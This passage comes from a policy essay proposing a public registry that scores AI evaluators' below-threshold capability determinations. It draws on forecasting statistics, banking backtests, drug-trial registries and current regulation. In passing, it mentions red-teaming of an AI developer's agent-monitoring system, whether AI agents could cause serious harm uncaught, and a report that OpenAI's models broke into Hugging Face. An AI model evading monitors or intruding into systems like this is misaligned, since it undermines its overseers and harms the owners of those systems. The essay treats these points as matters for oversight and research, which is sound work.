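3. Find where the new project is likely to fall in that distribution.

The planner then raises the estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. In the British figures that Flyvbjerg helped to produce in 2004, a road project needed an uplift of 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. For rail, the uplifts were 40% and 57%.

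An evaluator can treat the ten ratios in the same way. Eight of the ten were 2.4 or lower, so an 80% limit on the new model's score is 0.20 × 2.4, or 0.48, just under the threshold. Nine were 3.0 or lower, so a 90% limit is 0.60, which is over it. The choice of percentile therefore determines whether the model gets extra safeguards. Ten cases are too few for a 95% limit, because the next case has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding even the highest ratio on record. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 19 cases.

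*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) roughly agrees, advising that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a useful class. But it also shows that the corrections can change a lot as data accumulate. Between 2004 and 2020, the class of rail projects grew from 46 to 355, and the median correction fell from 40% to 19%. For roads, the correction at the 80th percentile rose from 32% to 47%.

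The method seems to work for construction. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% in 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made the method compulsory in 2003. An earlier Treasury study had found 38% in a broader set of public projects. After the change, 62% of projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, which used another method, 53% did, against a target of 70%.

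Part of the improvement is arithmetic, since a bigger budget is harder to exceed. Park also had to leave out canceled projects. The correction improved the average forecast, but individual projects were still hard to predict, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. An evaluator's corrected probability for a single model will likewise be a rough guide.

Other evidence is mixed. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with common alternatives on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, which followed one budgeting process from the inside, calls the method inaccurate and argues that trying to remove bias from cost estimates is futile. This criticism is a fair warning about how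 people choose a reference class, but it is hard to reconcile with Park's results.

### Multiplying the error bar

Physicists have a different remedy for measurements that disagree by more than their error bars allow. Raymond Birge proposed it in 1932, and the Particle Data Group, which compiles the accepted properties of subatomic particles, still uses a version. It calculates a scale factor from N measurements of the same quantity:

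S = √[sum of (distance from the average ÷ stated error)² ÷ (N − 1)]

If the stated errors are realistic, S should be close to 1. If S is larger, the group multiplies the error on the average by S and leaves the average unchanged.

A registry could instead use the distance between each first score and its retest, and divide by N because it isn't estimating an average. Suppose the ten earlier scores had the same relative sampling error as the new one, about 28%. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, S is about 2.6. Widening the new model's error bar by that factor gives a 10% chance that its true score is above 0.50.

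This is much lower than 25% because the formula treats errors in both directions as equally likely. None of the ten retests scored lower than the original, yet half of the wider bar covers the possibility that the model is weaker than it looked. Scale factors therefore work poorly for elicitation gaps. They would work better for errors with no consistent direction, such as the changes from METR's January 2026 revision of its test suite.

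Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* that physicists had consistently reported uncertainties that were too small. Widening error bars by a scale factor may not be enough, because extreme surprises are more common than a normal curve of any width allows. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements from medicine, physics and other fields and found that disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times as common as a normal curve would predict. For capability thresholds, the extreme cases are the ones that matter, so a registry that used this method would need a curve with heavier tails.

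### Learning from other evaluators' mistakes

The ten retests may not all be equally relevant. Suppose the evaluator making the new call had tested three of those models, all with ratios below 2.5, and other evaluators had tested the other seven, including both with high ratios. Three cases are too few to show much, though the evaluator could argue that their own record has no errors.

A hierarchical model takes a weighted average of the evaluator's record and everyone else's. In a simple version, the estimated error rate is:

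(own errors + m × others' error rate) ÷ (own cases + m)

Here m is the number of cases that the other evaluators' record counts for. The registry would estimate m from how much evaluators' error rates differ, with a larger m if the rates are similar. If m is 10, the estimate is (0 + 10 × 2/7) ÷ (3 + 10), or 22%. A good evaluator can lower its estimate despite the group's bad record, since after 30 retests without an error it would be 7%.

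The registry can pool domains in the same way. The public record includes no biology determinations that have clearly proved right or wrong, so a first estimate for biology would have to come mostly from determinations in cybersecurity and AI research. The model would give that estimate a wide range, since elicitation gaps in biology could be quite different from those in the other two domains.

The statistician Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that separate averages are not the best estimates when estimating three or more quantities. *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Efron and Morris, 1977) demonstrates this with 18 baseball players, predicting each player's batting average for the rest of a season from his first 45 times at bat. Moving each player's early average toward the group average reduced the total squared error by a factor of about 3.5.

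There are fewer AI evaluators than that, and m would be hard to estimate from only five or six. Pooling can also make a careless newcomer look too accurate, because they start with the group's error rate when their own may be far higher.

### Giving more weight to well-calibrated experts

When a registry has several experts' opinions about a model but few comparable retests, it could use Roger Cooke's method, described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The method tests the experts on questions to which only the organizers know the answers. For a registry, these could be questions about unpublished retests of older models.

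For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Each expert's weight is then:

weight = calibration score × information score

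The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

Suppose two experts each predict 20 retest scores. For the first expert, 1, 8, 9 and 2 of the actual scores fall in the four ranges, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert keeps underestimating the models, so the counts are 0, 5, 9 and 6, and the calibration score is 0.001. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 600 times the weight of the second. So if the first estimates a 30% chance that the new model would cross the threshold and the second estimates 3%, the combined estimate is 30%, whereas a plain average would be about 17%.

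Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with some of the test questions and measured performance on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence, though it would be more persuasive if it came from one of the method's critics instead of its inventor. It also only shows that skill carries over between questions in the same study. Someone who can predict retests of old models might still misjudge a new kind of model.

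For most below-threshold calls, the ratios with some pooling are probably the best starting point, because they preserve the direction of past errors and require only arithmetic. Cooke's method better suits judgments without a score to multiply, such as whether a model could stand in for a missing weapons specialist.

### What if elicitation has improved?

Evaluators can object that old errors are weak evidence about current methods. For example, a competent evaluator today would not repeat Meta's 2024 mistake of testing models without tools. Park lists a similar objection to reference class forecasting, that the future may not resemble the past.

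One answer is to give older cases less weight, though this doesn't always help the evaluator. If the five oldest retests count half as much as the others and include both high ratios, the 25% falls to 21%. If both high ratios are recent, it rises to 32%.

Running the evaluator's new method on the old models would give better evidence. Suppose a model first scored 0.20 and later scored 0.48 in a retest, a ratio of 2.4. If the model scores 0.40 under the new method, the remaining ratio is 1.2, and the registry can use that instead of 2.4. But the retesters' tools will have improved too, so someone should also repeat the retest, because the gap shrinks only if first tests improve faster than retests.

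Under Flyvbjerg's rule, construction managers could use a lower uplift only if they had evidence that they estimated significantly better than their predecessors. The same rule seems right for AI evaluators. Construction forecasters had also claimed better models and data, yet Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years.

### What if evaluators already allow for it?

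A cautious evaluator may already have added a margin for weak elicitation, so correcting the score again from the record would count the same error twice. If the evaluator had raised the score from 0.20 to 0.30 and the registry applied the ten ratios to 0.30, the calculated chance of error would be 42% instead of 25%.

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties in the assessment, such as under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". These two overlap, because under-elicitation is a large part of why past assessments were inaccurate, so a developer who added a separate margin for each would probably add too much. The ratios also include the chance variation in the earlier tests, so the evaluator shouldn't add the usual sampling error on top.

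British transport planners avoid the problem by applying the uplift to the cost before any allowance for risk. In 2004, the planners of an Edinburgh tram line estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingency and optimism. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the 57% rail uplift to the £255 million and got £400 million. Applying it to the £319 million total would have given about £500 million. Oxford Global Projects likewise removed contingency from past forecasts before measuring the overruns. The transport department's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, has a section on reconciling planners' own risk estimates with the uplifts.

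An entry should therefore record the raw score, any margin the evaluator added and the final probability separately. The registry could then apply the ratios to the raw score and publish the result next to the evaluator's own probability. It should score both probabilities. If the corrected probabilities do no better than the evaluators' own over the next 20 or 30 resolved calls, the registry should drop the correction.

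## When should a poor record trigger an independent review?

A registry should order an independent review when an evaluator has made more errors than would be plausible if their stated confidence were accurate. Suppose an evaluator determines 12 times that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold, with 95% confidence each time, and 3 of those determinations prove wrong. If the stated confidence were accurate and the determinations were independent of one another, three or more errors would occur only about 2% of the time.

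A registry that waited for three errors would miss many bad evaluators. An evaluator who claims a 5% error rate but is really wrong 20% of the time would reach three errors in only about 44% of such runs. Statisticians call this figure the power of the test.

Three errors are therefore good grounds for a review, though having fewer is only weak evidence that an evaluator can be trusted. Suppose one evaluator in five is overconfident, with a true error rate of 20%, and the rest are as accurate as they claim. About 85% of reviews would then fall on overconfident evaluators, but they would still make up about 12% of those who passed, compared with 20% of all evaluators before the test.

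More calls would make the trigger much more reliable. With 40 calls and a trigger at six errors, the registry would flag the same evaluator 84% of the time and still flag an accurate one less than 2% of the time. False alarms become more likely with more evaluators. If ten accurate evaluators each make 12 calls, there is an 18% chance that at least one reaches three errors.

### Errors that arrive together

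These figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true of calls that share a method. Suppose the 12 calls fall into four groups of three, and each group relies on a single set of tools, so its calls are either all right or all wrong. An evaluator whose 95% is accurate still expects 0.6 errors in total. But one bad group now produces three errors, and the chance of at least one bad group is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, which makes the trigger nine times as likely to flag an accurate evaluator.

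A registry could count errors with the same cause as a single error when it tests an evaluator's confidence. The assumptions listed in each entry would help it decide which errors share a cause. The evaluator should still recheck any unresolved determinations that rest on the failed assumption. If several evaluators fail at once because they all used the same flawed benchmark, it is more important to review the benchmark than the evaluators.

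A record also goes out of date. A developer that makes two explicit calls in each system card and publishes three cards a year takes two years to make 12 calls. If each call has a one-year horizon, the last resolves a year later. By then the staff who made the first calls may have left, and the tests may no longer be in use (OpenAI retired two of its three cyber tests within ten months). Counting only recent calls keeps the record current but weakens the test of the record even further, because there are fewer calls to count.

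It would also help to reopen entries when something in the world changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers for reassessing forecasts, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. Language models mostly drafted the report, under human direction, for the research organization RAND. An entry could name such an event in advance, and the evaluator would have to restate their probability when it happened, even if their record was spotless.

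### How bank regulators do it

The closest working precedent is the "traffic light" test that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced in 1996. Every day, a bank that uses its own risk model estimates a trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, and a bank with too many has to hold more capital. Under the original rules, the capital requirement was in essence the bank's own estimate times a multiplier:

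| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | What the supervisor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | The model is probably sound |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85, rising with each exception | The model may be at fault, and the bank has to argue otherwise |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | The model is at fault, and the supervisor investigates |

An accurate model falls in the red zone in about one in 4,000 tests, so supervisors can act on a red result without much debate. It reaches at least the yellow zone about 11% of the time, so a bank in the yellow zone gets a chance to explain. The Committee has since lowered the multipliers but kept the zones.

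Even with 250 results a year, the test is not very powerful. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should will still be in the green zone 44% of the time. The test also does not account for the size or timing of exceptions. A loss one dollar over the bank's estimate counts the same as a loss ten times the estimate, and a run of exceptions in one week counts the same as an equal number spread over a year. When markets fell in 2020, many banks had exceptions at once, and the European Union allowed supervisors to disregard those that didn't come from a flaw in the bank's model.

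Banks have responded by overestimating their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks and found two exceptions, where accurate estimates would have produced about 74. Higher risk estimates require a bank to hold more capital, and the banks evidently preferred that to an exception. AI evaluators who feared a review might likewise call every model dangerous.

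The graded response is worth copying. A registry could ask for an explanation after a few errors and presume a fault only after many. Its sample would be smaller, though, because no evaluator will make 250 determinations a year.

### Updating after each call

With so few calls, a registry would want to check an evaluator's record before the twelfth. But if it ran an ordinary 5% test after every call, even an accurate evaluator would eventually fail one. Abraham Wald's sequential test lets the registry check after every call while limiting the overall chance of wrongly failing an accurate evaluator.

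The registry keeps a running score that compares how well a 20% error rate and the claimed 5% rate explain an evaluator's record. The score starts at 1. Each wrong call multiplies it by 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, and each right call multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. The registry orders a review if the score reaches 20. An evaluator whose true error rate is 5% has at most a 1-in-20 chance of triggering a review, however many calls it makes.

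Three errors trigger a review if they fall within the first nine calls. If the third comes on the twelfth call, the score is only 13.6, so the evaluator from the opening example might escape review. The test requires stronger evidence because it allows the record to be checked at any time. It also takes more than 21 calls on average to catch a mediocre evaluator with an error rate of 20%.

Past success can hide a recent decline. After 20 correct calls, the score falls to 0.03, and it would take five errors in a row to trigger a review. Hospitals that monitor surgical deaths often use a variant in which the score cannot fall below its starting value. With that floor, three errors in a row are enough. However, the 1-in-20 guarantee no longer holds, because even an accurate evaluator will eventually have an unlucky run. The registry would therefore need a trigger above 20.

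Either version would also need to give open calls some credit for the months they had survived, because wrong calls tend to resolve first.

### One bad miss, or two evaluators who disagree

Some errors justify a review by themselves, just as a single plane crash justifies an investigation. A registry might review any call that an evaluator made with at least 99% confidence and that a second team confirmed was wrong. It might also review cases where a model the evaluator had cleared scored far over the threshold on a retest or contributed to serious harm. Unlike a count of errors, these triggers take severity into account. One error is weak evidence of an evaluator's general accuracy, but the review may expose a fault that affects calls on other models.

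Disagreement between two evaluators can be seen even sooner, because it doesn't depend on a ruling. For example, METR doubted Anthropic's August 2026 conclusion that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. After METR published its findings in November, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

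A registry should trigger a review when evaluators disagree in a way that would change what the developer does. Suppose the developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If one evaluator estimates 3% and another estimates 30%, their disagreement needs a review. Estimates of 30% and 60% are further apart but wouldn't need one, because the developer should apply safeguards either way.

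The reviewer would first have to find out what the two sides disagree about. Sarma and colleagues report that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about the timing of advanced AI, but that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Cotra's calculation shows how much a verdict can depend on how the reviewer interprets a measurement. The pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but progress also depends on computing power, so Cotra estimates that algorithms had to be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both computing power and labor, and in a simple model that weights them about equally, researchers would need a speedup of roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones are used up, which brings Cotra's rough guess to ten times. Anthropic's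 staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's models were unlikely to speed up researchers tenfold within six months. If Cotra is right, that judgment is less secure than a 1.9-fold rise in progress suggests. Cotra's estimate doesn't overturn it, because METR was judging a different company over a period that ended in the spring. But two evaluators could accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether METR was right.

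Agreement between evaluators is less informative than disagreement, because two evaluators who use the same tests can easily make the same mistake. If a review requires them to disagree, that mistake would never trigger one.

### Could quick questions make up the numbers?

An evaluator who makes only a few determinations a year could also answer 100 short questions that resolve within months. If the questions are independent, the evaluator claims 95% confidence on each, and the registry sets the trigger at 11 errors, the trigger would flag an evaluator with a 20% error rate more than 99% of the time. It would wrongly flag one with the claimed 5% error rate about 1% of the time.

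Writing and ruling on that many questions used to be the main difficulty. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used language models with web access to do both. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, the models drafted 14,073 questions, which automatic checks cut to 1,499, all due to resolve within about three months. An expert ruled on 100 of these by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three should have been void, and the automatic rulings were wrong on four, including two that mixed up yes and no.

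Even a 2% error rate in rulings on whether an evaluator's calls were right would make a trigger that looks for rare errors less reliable. An evaluator who is wrong 5% of the time would appear to be wrong 6.8% of the time, because most of the mistaken rulings would fall on calls that were right. The chance of falsely flagging an accurate evaluator would rise from about 1% to 8%. People should therefore check any ruling that counts against an evaluator.

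The questions also need to differ from each other. Bosse and colleagues warn that questions generated from recurring data, such as economic indicators, are highly correlated, which reduces what researchers can learn from them. A hundred questions about one model's benchmark scores would have the same problem. None of the 12 topics in their question set was AI capabilities. The largest were regulation, US government policy and the economy, and skill at predicting those may have little to do with skill at judging a model.

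The more serious objection is that calibration on short, clear questions may not carry over to long, vague ones, as the 2025 survey's results on OpenAI's risk levels suggested. The evaluator gets prompt feedback on the first kind but almost none on the second. Nobody can test this objection properly yet because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts to measure calibration with.

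A registry can still use quick questions to trigger a review, and serious overconfidence about retest scores would be enough. But a good score on quick questions should not cancel errors on the determinations themselves.

### What a reviewer would do

METR's *Updates* page lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. No record of errors prompted Anthropic to agree to them, but they show what a triggered review could look like.

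The most detailed review is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, which covers the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It reports that METR received a private supplement containing Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for acceleration, and the questions from the staff survey that Anthropic had mainly relied on. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had read passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

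METR graded five of the report's main claims on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with four and was uncertain about the fifth, that ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low.

Most of the problems were in the survey. It had 16 respondents, and the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who saw a 1% chance and people who saw a 49% chance had to give the same answer. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave a higher answer. METR thought this could bias the results toward lower risk, although it had no reason to believe that anyone had applied strong pressure. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff write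 in any percentage.

METR's review did not examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research was a good early proxy for those fields or for cybersecurity. Anthropic could veto publication, though it let the review appear without redactions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could again veto publication.

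The review was slow compared with the pace of releases. METR began on March 6 and published on May 8, nine weeks later. In the meantime, Anthropic issued a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold equity in the company they assess. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR's study of research acceleration drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact the result, but METR could disclose that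 Anthropic had done so. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Those redactions make it hard to judge the reviewer. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that others can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks the evidence itself is missing and outsiders should help produce it.

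That seems right for a triggered review too. Rereading the evaluator's documents probably wouldn't explain three wrong calls, so the reviewer should retest the models behind those calls, then every open call that shares a failed assumption, and then a random sample of the rest. The reviewer should also record their own probability for each open call, which would give them a track record too.

This kind of hands-on work doesn't have to take months. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Two people from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI in October. Retesting a model for weapons-related abilities would need different specialists and probably more time.

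METR has published a proposal for how developers could work with it on a regular basis. It covers three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding worse behavior.
- **Control:** whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Research acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

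The proposal is about losing control of AI, so a registry would need other reviewers for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

### What a false alarm costs

The right trigger depends on how an unnecessary review compares with a missed one. Take 100 evaluators with 12 calls each, all claiming 95%. Eighty of them are accurate, and 20 have a real error rate of 20%. On average:

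| Errors that trigger a review | Accurate evaluators reviewed | Overconfident evaluators missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

Lowering the trigger from three errors to two adds about eight unnecessary reviews and catches nearly six more overconfident evaluators. This is worthwhile if missing an overconfident evaluator is more than 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Lowering the trigger again, to a single error, is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 6.6 times as bad.

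An unnecessary review takes up scarce reviewers and could delay a harmless product by nine weeks. Missing a needed review lets a developer keep releasing models without safeguards based on bad determinations. Missed reviews seem clearly worse, at least when the determinations concern biological weapons. The registry can also avoid delays from unnecessary reviews by letting the developer release its next model during the review, as long as it applies the stronger safeguards.

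The registry could sensibly start by requiring a written explanation after one error, a retest of a few open calls after two, and a full review after three. Even the two-error trigger misses more than a quarter of the overconfident evaluators, so the registry should also review a few randomly chosen evaluators with clean records.

An evaluator could try to avoid a review by stating lower confidence. At 80% confidence, six errors in 12 calls would be as surprising as three were in the opening example. But 80% confidence that a model is not dangerous implies a one-in-five chance that it is, and at that level the developer should be applying the safeguards anyway.

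## Who would keep the record, and how might it be distorted?

No single organization has the access, independence and legal power to keep the record alone, so splitting the work would probably be best. Developers and evaluators would write the entries, an independent body would publish them, a separate panel would rule on them, and a regulator would make sure nobody left any out.

### Five possible keepers

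| Keeper | Access to models and data | Independence | Power to compel entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, for its own models | None | Only over its own staff |
| Industry body | Whatever members share | Weak | Only over members |
| Independent evaluator | By agreement with each developer | Good, unless it fears losing access | None |
| Government institute | Usually by agreement | Independent of companies, but exposed to politics | Usually none |
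| Regulator | Can demand it | Independent of companies, but exposed to politics | Yes, if the law allows it |

Developers could start keeping the record right away, but they have been poor at documenting their own changes of mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These grades cover what companies put in writing, so actual practice could be better or worse. Even so, a company should not be able to edit the only copy of its record.

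The obvious industry body to keep the record is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and the staff who develop it. A registry run by the forum would break that principle at the industry level, because members would control the record of their own mistakes. The forum would be better suited to agreeing on a common format for entries.

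An evaluator such as METR has the expertise to keep the record, but the record should include METR's own determinations, which it shouldn't score itself. It also depends on developers for access to their models, and it could lose that access by ruling against them. A government institute runs the same risk if companies give it models voluntarily, though it can handle classified information about weapons.

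The European Union has the most legal power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

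But the office is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A few people could publish entries, but ruling on them would take many more.

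### What developers already have to write

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring entries. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires two useful documents.

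The first is the company's safety framework. For each risk with defined tiers, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. METR (2025) has published a template framework that includes such estimates.

A company might write, for example, that it sees a 20% chance of reaching the next cybersecurity tier within six months and a 60% chance within 18. A registry could score that forecast with almost no changes. But the company itself decides when a model has reached a tier, so it could make its forecast come true by delaying the announcement. An outside panel would have to decide instead.

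The second document is the model report, which the company gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. It covers the test results, how the company elicited the model's abilities, and why the company considers the risk acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are close to resolution criteria. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months, with a changelog for each update, unless the model's capabilities and behavior are unchanged.

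The code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each risk needs a tier that the model has not reached, so every new model should produce at least four below-threshold calls, about twice as many as the OpenAI cards discussed earlier.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports the two laws require identical.

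| Document | Useful content | Who sees it | What is missing for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Estimated dates for reaching the next risk tier | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Probabilities are optional, and no outsider rules on the estimates |
| EU model report | Tests, elicitation, reasons for accepting the risk, and what would undermine them | Same as above | A required probability, a horizon and a ruling |
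| California and New York transparency reports | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | The public, with redactions | All of the above, and a common format |
| California and New York internal-use summaries | Assessments of risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | A state office, in confidence | All of the above, and public access |

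The EU code explicitly allows a company to express risk as "probability: unlikely", which can't be scored. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could comply with either without ever giving a number that someone could later check.

The rules on what companies must keep also have gaps. The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* requires signatories to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release, but the safety chapter allows them to delete a model's weights. Signatories must give outside evaluators access to models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. This access would help with early retests but not with those of retired models.

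New York may have the easiest route to better risk summaries. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, its Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act "as needed", a broad power that California's agency lacks. The department might try to require a probability and a time horizon in each summary, though a developer could argue in court that this goes beyond the act. An earlier version of the act required an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but lawmakers removed that requirement.

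Congress could also override both state laws, and a registry that relied only on the state reports could then lose its source material. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Auditors could use those visits to check open entries. A Senate draft would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

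### How drug trials got a registry

Medicine had a similar problem with selective records. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received results from all 74 trials in the study. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as positive. Anyone reading only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded.

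Registration makes researchers describe a trial publicly before they know the result. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Between May and October 2005, as the journals' deadline passed, the number of trials on the main US registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714, according to Zarin and colleagues (2005).

Getting researchers to report the results was harder. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials covered by the rule had met the deadline, and about 64% had reported at all. Regulators could impose large daily fines but had not done so. Similarly, developers would probably be more willing to make entries in a registry of determinations than to help anyone rule on them.

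Researchers also changed what they had promised to measure. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared published trials with their registrations and found that 31% of the adequately registered trials reported main outcomes that differed from the registered ones. The registry didn't prevent these changes, but outsiders could use it to detect them.

Registration may still have made reporting more honest. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterward. Other things changed over those decades, including the treatments new drugs were compared against, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

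### What rating agencies have to publish

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish how their past ratings turned out. For each grade, they report what share of borrowers defaulted and what share moved to another grade over one, three and ten years.

At first, each credit rating agency could choose how to calculate its performance statistics, and the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that the differences made them hard to compare. The SEC prescribed a single method in 2014. An agency must now account for every rating that was outstanding on a given date, with separate columns for debts that borrowers paid off and ratings that the agency withdrew, so it can't improve its default rate by quietly withdrawing its rating of a borrower in trouble. A registry should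 likewise start with every determination made in a given year and show how many are right, wrong, untested or withdrawn.

A rating agency's good record on one kind of debt may not carry over to another. Before the financial crisis, the agencies had decades of respectable results on company bonds. But Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Likewise, a developer's good record on cybersecurity determinations would be weak evidence that its next determination on biological weapons is correct.

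### Ways to distort a record

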